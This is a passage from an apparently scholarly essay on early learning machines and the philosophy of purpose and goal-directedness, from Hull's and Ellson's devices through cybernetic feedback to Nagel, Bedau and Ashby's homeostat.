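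Douglas Ellson's machine of 1935 followed Hull's theory more closely. Ellson hung a soft-iron pendulum on a spring, with three electromagnets, x, y and z, around it. When he closed the circuit, all three magnets pulled, and the pendulum moved to the strongest. An automatic device then changed that magnet's strength by altering the number of turns of wire in its winding. The device strengthened the magnet if it was z, which Ellson had chosen as the goal, and weakened it if it was x or y. Cordeschi reprints the strengths before every trial, but the table below gives only those at the start of each cycle, with the order in which the pendulum visited the magnets.

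| Cycle | x | y | z | Order of visits | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 70 | 30 | x, x, y, x, y, z | 5 |
| II | 70 | 50 | 40 | x, y, x, z | 3 |
| III | 50 | 40 | 50 | x, z | 1 |
| IV | 40 | 40 | 60 | z | 0 |

Each failure reduces a magnet's strength by 30, and the magnet regains two-thirds of its losses before the next cycle. Each success adds 10 to the strength of z. In the first cycle, x fails three times and falls from 100 to 10, then recovers to 70. The visits occur in the same order as the responses of Hull's imaginary organism.

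Cordeschi suggests that this may be the first detailed match between the intelligent performance of an organism and that of an artificial model. But Hull invented the organism's figures rather than taking them from an animal, and Ellson designed his machine to reproduce them. The match also depends on how ties were resolved. In the full table, x is level with its strongest rival four times, and the pendulum goes to x each time, so x must have had some small advantage that the round figures do not show. If z had won its ties with x, the errors would have been five, two, one and none.

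Ellson did show that a physical machine can carry out Hull's arithmetic. Nothing in the apparatus marks z as the right magnet before the pendulum touches it, but by the fourth cycle the pendulum goes straight to z because of what happened in the first three. This is an improvement by the standard Ellson built in, and McDougall had said no machine could do this.

### Ross and Smith's maze runner

Thomas Ross, who studied at the University of Washington, designed his machines differently. According to History-Computer's *Who was Thomas Ross?*, the first was a motor-driven mechanical arm that searched five parallel paths of an upright maze, one after another, for the way through. He described it in "Machines That Think" (Scientific American, 1933).

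He worked on his second machine with the psychologist Stevenson Smith, who demonstrated it in Seattle in 1935. Time reported that it had taken five years to perfect. It was about a foot long and ran on three wheels along a 40-foot track with twelve forks, each with one dead-end branch. Popular Science's *Mechanical Rat Finds Way in Maze* (1935) and other press reports describe its first two runs. On the first, it turned right at every fork. When it hit the bumper at a dead end, it reversed past the fork and then went forward along the left branch. On the second, it made no mistakes.

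The machine's memory is a disc with twelve tabs, one for each fork. The disc turns as the machine moves along the track, completing one revolution by the end. Each tab is either up or down, and its position determines which way the machine turns at that fork. A collision on the first run changes the tab's position, so the machine takes the other branch on the second run.

Twelve tabs can record any of 4,096 different courses, but according to Cordeschi the dead end was on the right at all twelve forks, so the demonstration tested only one of them. A machine with a single switch that meant "turn left from now on" would also have had a perfect second run. A track with some dead ends on the left and some on the right would have been a better test of the disc.

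Even on such a track, the machine would select its tabs only by counting forks. If somebody started it at the second fork after the first run, with the disc in its usual starting position, it would use the first fork's tab there and the previous fork's tab at each later fork. It would go wrong wherever two neighbouring forks needed different turns.

Smith told reporters that no living organism could be relied on to avoid mistakes after a single practice run. He meant this as praise for the maze runner, but it is also a reason to doubt that rats learn as it does. Thorndike's cats improved gradually and with many reversals. Hull meant his principles to explain that sort of improvement, and the machine uses none of them. It has no tendencies that grow with success, weaken gradually with failure or recover after a rest.

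In 1937 Hugh Bradner, of Miami University in Ohio, described a cart that learned by trial and error. According to *Maze Solver*, it measured 12 inches by 6 and had two wheels at the front, a driving wheel in the middle and a steering wheel near the back.

### The psychic machine

Hull had wanted something much more ambitious than these devices. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* he wrote of a "psychic" machine with ample provision for pure stimulus acts. He thought it could reach a degree of "freedom, spontaneity, and power to dominate its environment" that would astonish even the designers of ordinary automatic machines. He imagined it carrying an inner copy of events and being able to act on that copy before the events happened, whereas an ordinary "rigid-type" machine does the same thing every time.

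Hull called this quality ultra-automaticity. Cordeschi points out that Hull defined it mostly by contrast with the automaticity of the steam engine or the electric motor. Hull and Krueger wrote that modern industry was constantly demanding more automatic machines, and that if it began to need ultra-automatic ones, engineers would explore the possibilities fairly quickly.

In 1935, after deriving a form of insight from association, Hull said that a clever engineer might conceivably build a lifeless mechanism that showed it, but nobody built one for him. He had written in his Idea Books in 1930 that his years of study would let him "keep well ahead of the pack", but by the middle of the decade he had given up his plans to build more machines. He gives no reason in the published notebooks. According to Cordeschi, Hull's programme never got beyond simple models of conditioning.

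### Hull's shortcut

Hull had stopped building machines but still used them in argument. In his 1936 address he suggested how to settle the dispute between Weiss and Eddington over whether adaptive behaviour is ultimately physical. Eddington had said that a world of electrons might contain nonsense but not "damned nonsense". Hull enjoyed the fact that Eddington, the physicist, insisted on something non-physical, while Weiss, the psychologist, insisted on something non-psychological. He thought their disagreement turned on Eddington's word "reach", and so on how far a theory that starts from electrons can get.

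The direct way to prove Eddington wrong would be to derive Hull's six postulates from physics. Physicists would start with electrons and protons and deduce that stimuli leave traces, that rewards strengthen connections, and so on. Hull's theorems would then continue the chain to purposive behaviour, and perhaps one day to moral behaviour. Hull called this the natural goal of science, but he admitted that physics was very far from it. In a footnote, he suggested a shortcut through a machine. His argument has the following steps:

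1. The six postulates imply the theorems about adaptive behaviour, if the proofs are sound.
2. Suppose somebody can build a machine that behaves exactly as the six postulates describe, using inorganic materials of the kind that physicists have already derived from electrons and protons.
3. In suitable surroundings, such a machine must then show the adaptive behaviour in the theorems.
4. Suppose that somebody tries the machine and it does.
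5. Then purely physical means can "reach" adaptive behaviour of this kind.

The argument is good in form. It replaces the brain with parts that nobody thinks contain a mind, so it does not require physicists to explain the brain. Hull probably overstated how much physicists had derived about ordinary materials by 1937, but he did not need that claim, since neither McDougall nor Eddington thought a mercury switch required a psychic cause.

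The fourth step is less decisive than it looks. If the proofs are sound and the machine obeys the postulates, it must behave as the theorems say. A failure would show that Hull had made a mistake in a proof or that the engineer had made one in the machine. The step is still useful because it can expose a missing assumption that a person reading the proof might supply without noticing.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, and Hull claimed only that work on it had begun. He cited the machines of Krueger, of Bennett and Ward, and of Ellson, each of which partly satisfied some of the postulates. Krueger's cells charge, discharge and recover. Ellson's magnets permanently keep part of every gain and loss, as Postulate 5 requires. Under Postulate 4, the failure of one response also weakens others, but in Ellson's machine z stays at 30 through all five failures of the first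 cycle. His pendulum always reaches z eventually, so it cannot show the discouragement of Theorem VI, in which an organism gives up although the right response is available.

The largest gap between these machines and Hull's theory concerns Postulate 6, that every reaction produces a stimulus inside the organism. Theorems X to XIII all use the anticipatory goal reaction, which guides behaviour through such a stimulus. No machine of the period had an anticipatory goal reaction. Ellson's pendulum tries one magnet after another, which resembles what Hull called seeking, but nothing in it anticipates z, so by Hull's definitions it does not strive for z or have z as a goal.

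The machines therefore refuted McDougall's claim that no machine could improve through experience, but they did not refute Eddington's position. He had already conceded that physical science could explain reflexes, and everything engineers had built by 1937 fell within that concession.

### What a working machine shows about animals

If somebody had filled all these gaps and built a complete psychic machine, it would have shown that a physical mechanism can produce the behaviour, but not that animals have that mechanism.

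In 1938 Ross rejected the persistent belief that anyone who builds a learning machine must think it physically resembles the mechanism of human or animal learning. He argued that a working machine shows that "a machine is capable of that kind of performance", but not that only this sort of machine is, because engineers know many cases in which quite different mechanisms produce the same result. For example, two machines of 1935 both eliminate their errors, but by different mechanisms. Ellson's pendulum adjusts the strengths of competing magnets, and the maze runner moves tabs on a disc.

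Cordeschi reads Hull as hoping that the models would prove his theory true if they behaved exactly as the postulates predicted. In his footnote, however, Hull concludes only that physical means can produce the behaviour, which would follow even if rats worked in some other way. He expected experiments on animals to settle whether the postulates are true of rats.

In 1935 Ross also proposed testing psychological theories by building a machine on the principles a theory assumes and comparing its behaviour with that of intelligent creatures. Such a test is more informative when the machine fails. If the machine follows the theory faithfully and does not learn, the theory has left something out, whereas success may also be consistent with several rival theories.

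A close comparison with animals can still eliminate some rival mechanisms. Both machines of 1935 eventually stop making errors, but Ellson's takes four cycles and the maze runner only a single run. An animal that improves slowly and sometimes relapses is more like Ellson's machine. If an experimenter found that one failed response weakened others, Ellson's machine would be a poor model too. Each such comparison makes it less likely that the resemblance is an accident, though no number of them would rule out every alternative mechanism.

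Journalists sometimes missed the difference between doing the same thing and working the same way. Waldemar Kaempffert of the *New York Times* wrote about the machines after Norman Krim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exhibited one to electrical engineers, and a New Zealand newspaper reprinted the article in April 1934. In *Uncanny Skill*, Kaempffert reported that about 20 psychologists and physicists had built such devices, and that they regarded them as analogues and hardly imagined that they were exact duplicates of the human apparatus. A few paragraphs later, just after warning that reasoning by analogy is deceptively bad logic, he wrote that the lamps and switches undoubtedly "actually duplicate the mechanisms of response" that distinguish people from stones.

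### Hull's rule for analogies

The rule Hull stated for water settling in a hollow also applies to the machines: a resemblance is more than an analogy only if both phenomena follow from the same postulates by the same reasoning.

Hull did not decide the case of the water, but we can apply his rule to it because there is a good theory of moving water. The water settles because friction uses up its energy. If somebody pours the same amount into the same hollow the next day, it will swing just as far as before, because the first settling had no lasting effect. Under Hull's fifth postulate, an organism keeps part of every loss in the strength of a tendency, so after a rest the tendency starts weaker than it did the first time. The two derivations are different, so by his rule the resemblance is only an analogy.

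The same rule gives different results for the three machines. The order of visits in Ellson's machine follows from much the same rules of gain, loss and recovery as the order of responses in Hull's table, so the resemblance is real. But it is incomplete, because Hull's x and y also recover a little while the organism tries something else, and the magnets do not. In Baernstein and Hull's device, the lamp responds to each of two signals because their wires share a tube. Nothing in the principle of redintegration corresponds to this explanation, so the resemblance is superficial. The maze runner's improvement follows from the setting of its tabs, not from any of Hull's postulates.

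Under this rule, whether two things are essentially the same depends on the level at which a theory describes them. A dog's brain and Krueger's batteries differ in chemistry, but if both satisfy the same postulates about stimuli and responses, Hull would count their conditioning as the same phenomenon. Ross accepted this too when he said that he was looking for the type of function between stimulus and response and was not trying to imitate nerves or muscles.

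But to apply the rule, one must already have a correct theory of the animal. Ellson's pendulum and Hull's imaginary organism obey nearly the same rules, but this doesn't show whether a real cat obeys them. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a response or a reward in the machine. Treating the lamp as saliva and a visit to z as success are the builder's choices, even if they seem natural. Hull's rule prevents a careless choice from proving much, because if the translation is unsuitable, the postulates will soon predict something the machine does not do.

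### Consciousness and the robot

Eddington's responsible man is conscious, but Hull's postulates do not mention consciousness. Hull said in his address that he was not denying that consciousness exists, only that it had what he called logical priority, meaning that a theory of behaviour has to begin with it. He had found no theorem that would be easier to prove with a postulate about consciousness. He thought consciousness was itself a problem to be solved, and so was not much use for solving others.

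Hull invited those who disagreed to follow his method by stating their postulates about consciousness and deriving a series of connected theorems that agreed with the facts. If they succeeded, he said, psychologists should accept consciousness into the theory of behaviour at once. He was not hopeful, since philosophers had started from conscious experience for several centuries without producing even a small system of this kind.

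This is a good reply to anyone who says that an organism must be conscious to vary its responses or settle on the right one. It does not explain why people have experiences, and Hull did not claim that it did. It also leaves open whether a psychic machine would have any. Neither the six postulates nor the theorems mention experience, so checking that a machine's behaviour fits them all would not show whether it was conscious.

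Hull's explanation of his opponents' motives is less convincing. He traced their insistence on consciousness to medieval theology, which needed something that caused a person's conduct and could survive death to be rewarded or punished for it. Even if he was right about the history, a belief with a bad origin can still be true. McDougall had also argued from people's first-hand knowledge of foresight and desire, without relying on life after death. One could explain Hull's position by his motives just as easily. Mills (1998), in *Control*, a history of behaviourism, describes a belief in "biomechanical materialism" as the hidden force behind Hull's theorising.

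In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Hull recommended imagining the organism from time to time as a self-maintaining robot made of materials as unlike the human body as possible. He worried that a psychologist who watches a rat in a maze and wonders what he would do in its place may unknowingly credit the rat with his own foresight. If he imagines a robot instead, he has to ask which part of it does the foreseeing and how. Hull still held this view in his last book, where he wrote, as Cordeschi quotes him, that even highly complex automatic behaviour gives no more reason for "indulging in anthropomorphism" than the simple kind does.

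Imagining a robot helps a psychologist who credits rats with too much, but not one who overlooks some of a rat's real foresight because he cannot yet think how to build it into a machine.

### Do critics keep changing the standard?

Supporters of the machines also had a complaint about the critics. Ross imagined a critic who says, "That is intelligent behavior—a machine could never do that." When a machine does it, the critic can decide that the behavior was not intelligent after all. Cordeschi connects this with what the computer scientist Marvin Minsky later called objection by "redefinition", and with a joke Douglas Hofstadter made popular, that artificial intelligence is whatever nobody has done yet.

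The complaint would be fair if McDougall had watched Ellson's pendulum and replied that improvement with practice had never mattered. He had used improvement as a mark of purpose because he thought machines incapable of it. Once a machine had improved with practice, he could still argue from his other marks, but he had to revise or abandon the argument from improvement.

It is unfair to accuse people of retreating if they drew their line before the machines existed. Hull himself wrote in 1930 that simple trial and error does not show the type of purpose that involves a plan. Anyone who said in 1935 that Ellson's pendulum had no plan was applying Hull's five-year-old standard. Kaempffert was not retreating either. He admired Krim's machine and others like it, but he thought that to say such a machine "thinks" was "simply to abuse words". Popular Science even described the maze runner as a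 demonstration of how automatic reflexes differ from thinking.

People may also have good reason to change a standard after a machine has met it. If a child made every wrong turn in a maze once and then went through without a mistake, most people would conclude that she had understood something about the maze. When they learn that twelve tabs on a disc can do the same, they realize that a perfect second run is weaker evidence of understanding than they had thought. They can reasonably look for a better test, as long as they can say what it should detect and are willing to apply it to animals too. A critic who dismisses the maze-running machine because it would get lost if somebody removed a fork should find out whether a rat would also get lost.

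## Persistence and feedback as tests of purpose

Ellson's pendulum did better because of its earlier errors. A guided torpedo instead corrects its course on the way to the ship. From 1943 onwards, several engineers, psychologists and philosophers proposed that a system has a purpose if it corrects itself like this, or if it reaches the same end whatever the circumstances.

### Craik's reply to McDougall

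Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who died in 1945, took over Hull's practice of thinking about organisms as machines and, according to Cordeschi, meant to pursue it "even more unswervingly" than Hull had. He thought McDougall had the wrong machines in mind. Craik said that only a machine "lacking in feedback" is rigid, and engineers were by then building machines that had it.

McDougall's guinea-pig turns back towards its hole when a hand pushes it off course. A clockwork car pushed off course drives away in the new direction, because its heading has no effect on its wheels. But suppose the car has a light-sensitive cell on each side and steers towards the side that receives more light. If there is a lamp in the hole, this car will also turn back.

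Engineers call this negative feedback: control that uses the difference between a present state and a set state to reduce that difference. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains it with the governor that James Watt invented for steam engines in 1788. Two metal balls spin round a shaft turned by the engine. If the engine speeds up, the balls fly outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If it slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens further. The engine therefore keeps roughly the same speed when its load or the steam pressure changes.

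Craik also used feedback to address the puzzle of how a future state could cause present action. The present position of the governor's balls moves the valve, although the governor may seem to act for the sake of a speed that the engine has not yet reached. Hull had also replaced the future cause with a present one, a reaction acquired from past meals. The governor needs no such history and works correctly the first time somebody starts the engine.

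### The classification of 1943

In 1943, the same year as Craik's reply, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow used negative feedback to give a general account of purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to the war, when Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The paper counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and classifies behaviour by a series of questions, each of which applies only if the answer to the one before is yes.

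| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive, such as a thrown object or a bird soaring on the wind |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless, such as a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on? | Feedback, or "teleological" | Non-feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog |
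| Does the object act on where the goal is going to be? | Predictive, such as a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive, such as an amoeba following a source |

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They held that only some machines are purposeful. A clock is useful to people, but its movement is not directed to any final condition. A gun can be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. A target-seeking torpedo, however, has a purpose of its own.

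Rosenblueth and his colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, so they tied purpose to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses to bring the glass to his mouth but does not choose which muscles contract. They called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation.

They also ranked predictions by order. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, but someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's. Using a sling or a bow requires a still higher order. They suggested that humans might differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage, since a rat's or a dog's nervous system probably could not manage the third or fourth order.

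The best evidence that this approach is useful is that it explains how purposeful movement fails. Suppose a machine is 10 centimetres to the left of its target, and each correction moves it one and a half times as far as the error. It goes to 5 centimetres on the right, then 2.5 on the left, and soon settles. If each correction is two and a half times the error, it goes to 15 centimetres on the right, then 22.5 on the left, and swings more widely each time. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, show a similar pattern. Their hands are steady at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. An observer who knew only that the patient wanted the water could not have predicted these swings. Rosenblueth and colleagues inferred that the cerebellum's main function is to control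 feedback in purposeful movement.

The classification is less clear about whether purpose requires feedback at all. The paper says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, yet it includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. One example is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim by sight. One could reconcile the two statements by saying that a signal from the goal at some time is enough, since the snake saw the frog before it struck. But another of the paper's examples is a machine that cannot detect light and that somebody has set to hit a lamp. In that case, only the person who aimed the machine ever received a signal from the lamp.

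The paper keeps the word "teleology" but drops the idea of a cause in the future. It applies the word to behaviour controlled by error, the difference between the object's present state and the final state. A teleological system in this sense can be completely deterministic, so McDougall's choice between mechanism and teleology is unnecessary.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought these definitions far too loose. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless lamp-post behaves whenever traffic passes it. The 1943 paper also left "correlation" undefined, so Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated. In that sense, a clock that happens to run down just as a train leaves the station has reached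 a final condition correlated with another event, and could count as purposeful. Yet the 1943 paper had used a clock to show that some machines are not purposeful.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Suppose a torpedo steers by propeller noise, and a ship tows a noisier decoy, which the torpedo follows. Because people know that the navy that fired the torpedo wanted to hit the ship, they say the decoy fooled it. Nothing in the torpedo's movements shows that its goal was the ship rather than the noise.

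In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in the earlier paper. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if the car had suitable sense organs and controls instead of a human driver.

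They also separated a machine's goal from its designer's. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their example of a weapon whose organisation directs it to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intention. By this standard the torpedo's goal is the noise, so the decoy has not fooled it. This answer to Taylor is consistent, but it has a drawback. If a machine's goal is whatever it actually steers towards, the machine can hardly pursue the wrong goal, although it can still fail to reach the one it has.

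The car example is a better argument, because Taylor has to answer it by saying what the machine lacks. One answer is that the two cars behave alike only for a while. If the driver sees that the man is his brother, he may brake, whereas the mechanism will brake only if somebody has designed it to respond to that fact. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that a more elaborate mechanism would brake too, and Taylor would then have to find another difference.

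Taylor himself held that purposive behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used both words broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor would say that the man believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. This makes the view more plausible for animals, but harder to use against machines. If a belief need not be a conscious thought, anyone who denies that the car has beliefs must first say what a belief consists of. Taylor also pointed out that the thesis was old, since Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, and his examples included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

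### The same end by different routes

Other writers in the 1950s and early 1960s tried to define goal-directedness more exactly, by what a system achieves over a range of circumstances rather than by whether it has a feedback circuit.

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff analysed the match between an action and its surroundings. When a hunter shoots at a flying duck, the duck's flight before the shot determines both where the duck will be and, because the hunter is watching, where he points the gun. If the duck had flown higher, he would have aimed higher. Sommerhoff called such a match directive correlation. It exists if, over some range of earlier conditions, the action and the surroundings vary together so that each matched pair produces the result, while mismatched pairs do not. A man who fires straight ahead with his eyes shut may hit a duck, but he would have aimed the same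 way wherever the duck flew.

R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), treated a system's behaviour as more plastic the larger the set of circumstances in which it would reach its goal. Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), described systems whose parts compensate for one another, and he later named two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. As Tugby summarises them, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches it from different starting positions or by alternative paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on the way to the outcome.

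One of Nagel's examples is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster, and if it sweats, its muscles release water into the blood. The blood can return to this level from different starting concentrations and after different disturbances.

Tugby notes that plasticity and persistence describe how a system works now, so they require neither a designer nor a history of natural selection. A thermostat that came together by accident would still be goal-directed. Tracing its goal to a designer's intention would only explain one kind of directedness by another. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) adopts Nagel's criteria of plasticity and persistence and applies them to a beetle that steers by polarised light, without requiring the beetle to intend anything.

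### The marble in the bowl

A marble placed anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if knocked away. Its movement is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say that the marble and the bowl have a goal. Water settling in a hollow, which had troubled Hull, is a similar case. Nagel conceded that if all such systems counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything.

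He therefore required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent of each other, meaning that the laws of nature allow any value of one alongside any value of another. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau found this requirement unclear and worked through several versions of it.

| Further condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because the temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity |
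| At least two independent forces restore the end state | A steel pendulum above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and the muscles fail it, because each responds separately to the blood |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most goal-directed systems fail it, because restoring forces balance disturbances whenever the system works properly |
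| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl meets it |

Nagel proposed the last condition in reply to a critic. He pointed out that if Watt's governor is disconnected from the engine, the balls can spin at any spread while the engine runs at any speed. The two depend on each other only because of how they are connected, not because of a law of nature alone. Bedau answers that a marble in a bowl is no different. If the bowl's sides are sawn off, nothing brings the marble back, so its return also depended on how the parts were arranged.

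The 1943 classification offers another way to exclude the marble. The energy for its return comes from gravity and from whoever knocked it, so its behaviour is passive, and under the classification only active behaviour can be purposeful. But the same rule excludes the soaring bird, even when it is looking for prey, so whether something supplies its own energy seems to be a poor guide to whether it has a goal.

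One could also say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau objects that there are surely undiscovered creatures whose goals interest nobody, and that caring whether a marble returns does not give it a purpose. He concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work and an account of goals has to mention what is good. Others look instead to why the behaviour occurs.

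His examples do show that plasticity and persistence are not enough to make behaviour goal-directed. They are less damaging to someone who thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees and accepts that a marble has it to the lowest degree. But that person cannot use plasticity and persistence to show that a rat differs in kind from a pendulum.

### Goals that are missing and goals that compete

A dog may dig for a bone that somebody has taken away. The missing bone cannot send the dog signals, and the dog cannot reach any final condition with respect to it, but the dog is still digging for the bone. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty in a 1959 article on teleology. It affects definitions of purpose that involve a relation to an actual object, including the 1943 definition.

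Braithwaite's definition mentions only a kind of outcome, but an observer who uses it must have seen similar behaviour succeed before. Tugby quotes the philosopher Lowell Nissen, who called such accounts "trial and success" theories and complained that they ignore goals that nobody ever reaches. The cybernetic writers have particular difficulty with the machine whose corrections are too large, so that it swings ever more widely past its target. They describe it as directed to the target, although it may never hit it.

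Scheffler's second difficulty arises if we stop requiring that purposive behaviour succeed. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. It may be waiting for a mouse, but crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. Many end states fit the same behaviour, so when the cat reaches none of them, its behaviour does not show which was its goal.

The usual remedy is to consider what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out. It would have chased the mouse, and turned if the mouse had dodged. However, the cat would presumably have chased a bird too, so this does not show that it was waiting for a mouse. A cat that is waiting for a mouse can also fail the test, because it may run away if a dog arrives at the same moment as the mouse. One could add that the cat would chase the mouse unless something interfered, but the definition is circular if "interfered" only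 means "stopped it pursuing its goal".

Tugby compares this with attempts to define fragility. Defining a fragile glass as one that would break if dropped fails for a glass packed in foam, which is fragile but would not break. Many philosophers responded by treating fragility as a real property that explains the breaking and does not reduce to a list of "if" statements. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be this kind of property, a power that certain complex systems have.

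This would disappoint those who hoped to eliminate goals from science, but it would not help McDougall much. An engineer can open the torpedo, follow the wires from the microphone to the rudder, and work out what it would steer towards even if it had never hit anything. If goal-directedness is a power, the torpedo may get it from its circuit. Someone observing the cat can't work out its goal this way, because nobody has a wiring diagram of the cat.

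### Correction during an act and correction afterwards

Hull's organism with the responses x, y and z does well by Nagel's marks. Suppose that something halves the strength of z, from 1.9 to 0.95, at the start of the fourth cycle. By Hull's rules the organism makes x, whose strength drops to 0.5, and then y, whose strength drops to 0.3. Meanwhile x recovers only to 0.8, so the organism makes z next and gets the reward. It has compensated for the disturbance after two errors. Under the 1930 rules it also reaches z from other starting strengths, because repeated failure eventually brings x and y below z. If failure weakened z as well, as Hull assumed in 1937, the organism would reach z from a narrower range of starting strengths and give up outside that range.

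The organism's goal is harder to identify. If z opens a door and the organism then eats, it has plastically and persistently reached the open door, the food and the end of hunger. In a box where nothing works, it will go through x, y and z without reaching any of these outcomes. Scheffler's questions about the cat apply here too.

The organism does much worse if the test is whether the error corrects the movement. Suppose x is a sweep of the paw that passes just to the left of the loop. Nothing guides the paw to the right while it is moving. The sweep fails, and x loses 0.9, just as it would have if the paw had missed by a foot. A child playing hot and cold can steer by the "warmer" or "colder" she hears at every step. Hull's organism is like a child who makes a complete guess, hears "no", and has to guess again.

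The American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer drew this contrast in 1960, in a passage Cordeschi quotes. Feedback control concerns the current response. In learning by doing, according to the law of effect, the automatic control concerns "not a response as it occurs" but the response on some future occasion in the same or a similar situation. Cordeschi applies the point to the 1935 maze runner, which learned through feedback only in the weaker sense.

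It is partly true that the whole cycle, from the first x to z, is a single stretch of behaviour and that each failure changes its course. This is why the organism persists at all. But the organism learns from a failure only that something was wrong, not how far or in which direction. The next act therefore has no "margin of error", in the terms of Rosenblueth and colleagues, to reduce.

The organism could still have a purpose by their standard, since they called the snake's strike purposeful without feedback. But the snake sees the frog before it strikes, while Hull's organism receives nothing from the goal before its first success. Its hunger signals that something is missing, but has no connection with z in particular.

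Hull's account also has an advantage, because it covers learning. Suppose that the load on a steam engine rises every day at noon. Watt's governor lets the engine slow down each time before it opens the valve, and after a thousand days it does no better than on the first, because it has no tendency that success could strengthen. The 1943 paper's classification leaves out learning too, and the paper predicted that the learning and memory of any robot then possible would be "quite rudimentary". A cat in a puzzle box uses feedback and also learns. It guides its paw to the loop by sight, and the next day it reaches for the loop sooner.

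### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat, a machine that combined feedback with trial and error. He described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Cordeschi repeats a question that the psychologist W. Sluckin asked in 1954: "What would McDougall have said to Ashby's homeostat?"

The machine has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot that can swing to either side of a middle position. The further a magnet swings, the more current its unit sends out. This current goes to coils beside all four magnets, including its own, so each magnet pushes and pulls the others. Settings determine how strongly each current acts and in which direction. With some settings the magnets return to the middle after a push, while with others they drive one another to the ends of their range.

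A simplified version with two units shows why. Let p and q be the distances of two magnets from the middle. Suppose that each tends to return by itself, and that each also responds to the other:

- rate of change of p = −p + aq
- rate of change of q = −q + bp

The numbers a and b are the settings. If a times b is less than 1, both magnets return to the middle. If it is more than 1, almost any push sends them further and further away. With a = 2 and b = 1, the product is 2, so the system is unstable. If b changes to −1, the product is −2, and the magnets swing back and forth less and less until they stop.

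Ashby gave each of the machine's four units a switch with 25 positions, and took the settings for these positions from a table of random numbers instead of choosing ones that would work. When a magnet swings too far from the middle, a relay closes, and every few seconds the switch moves on by one position until the magnet comes back. The four switches allow 390,625 combinations. The machine leaves those that fail and stays with the first one that keeps all four magnets near the middle, without calculating which would work.

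Ashby could then reverse a connection, so that a current which had steadied a magnet now pushed it away. The magnets would swing out and the switches would step until the machine became stable again with different settings. He could also join two magnets with a rod so that they had to move together, and the machine would reach settings that kept it stable with the rod in place.

The homeostat shows several of McDougall's marks of purpose. It persists while the disturbance lasts, varies its means, and stops when it has brought about a particular kind of change. His requirement that the whole body take part also has a parallel, since every magnet affects all the others. But the machine does nothing until something disturbs it. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

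This may be only a more complicated way of settling, rather than purpose. If the switch positions are counted among the machine's variables, along with the positions of the magnets, the whole machine moves from state to state until it reaches one that it does not leave, as a marble does on a shaken tray with a few deep hollows. Ashby would not have objected to this description, since he defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps certain essential variables within limits and regarded it as a form of stability.

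But if somebody reverses a wire in the homeostat, the machine loses the arrangement that used to bring its magnets back, and it finds another. The marble rolls away for good if somebody saws off the sides of the bowl, so Bedau's sawn bowl is a poor parallel. The relay also makes the end state fairly clear. If Ashby had wired it to close when the magnets were near the middle, the machine would have stayed only with settings that kept them away from the middle.

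The homeostat has a better claim to a goal than Watt's governor does by the tests of plasticity and persistence, so anyone who denies that the homeostat has a goal needs a different test. McDougall's was improvement, and Tolman likewise required a readiness to learn better means. The homeostat does badly on this test. Suppose Ashby reverses a wire, waits for the machine to settle, restores the wire, waits again, and then reverses it a second time. Unless the current settings happen to suit both conditions, the machine has to search again from where its switches now stand. It keeps no record of the settings that worked the first time, whereas Hull's organism starts its second cycle with z at 1.3 instead of 1.0.

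## Acting because of the result

Hull's organism keeps a record of which responses have paid off, so past results help to explain what it does now. The American philosopher Larry Wright made this kind of explanation the test of purpose. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), which extended a paper of 1973 on functions, he proposed that an agent does B for the sake of a goal G if two conditions hold:

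- Tendency: B tends to bring about G.
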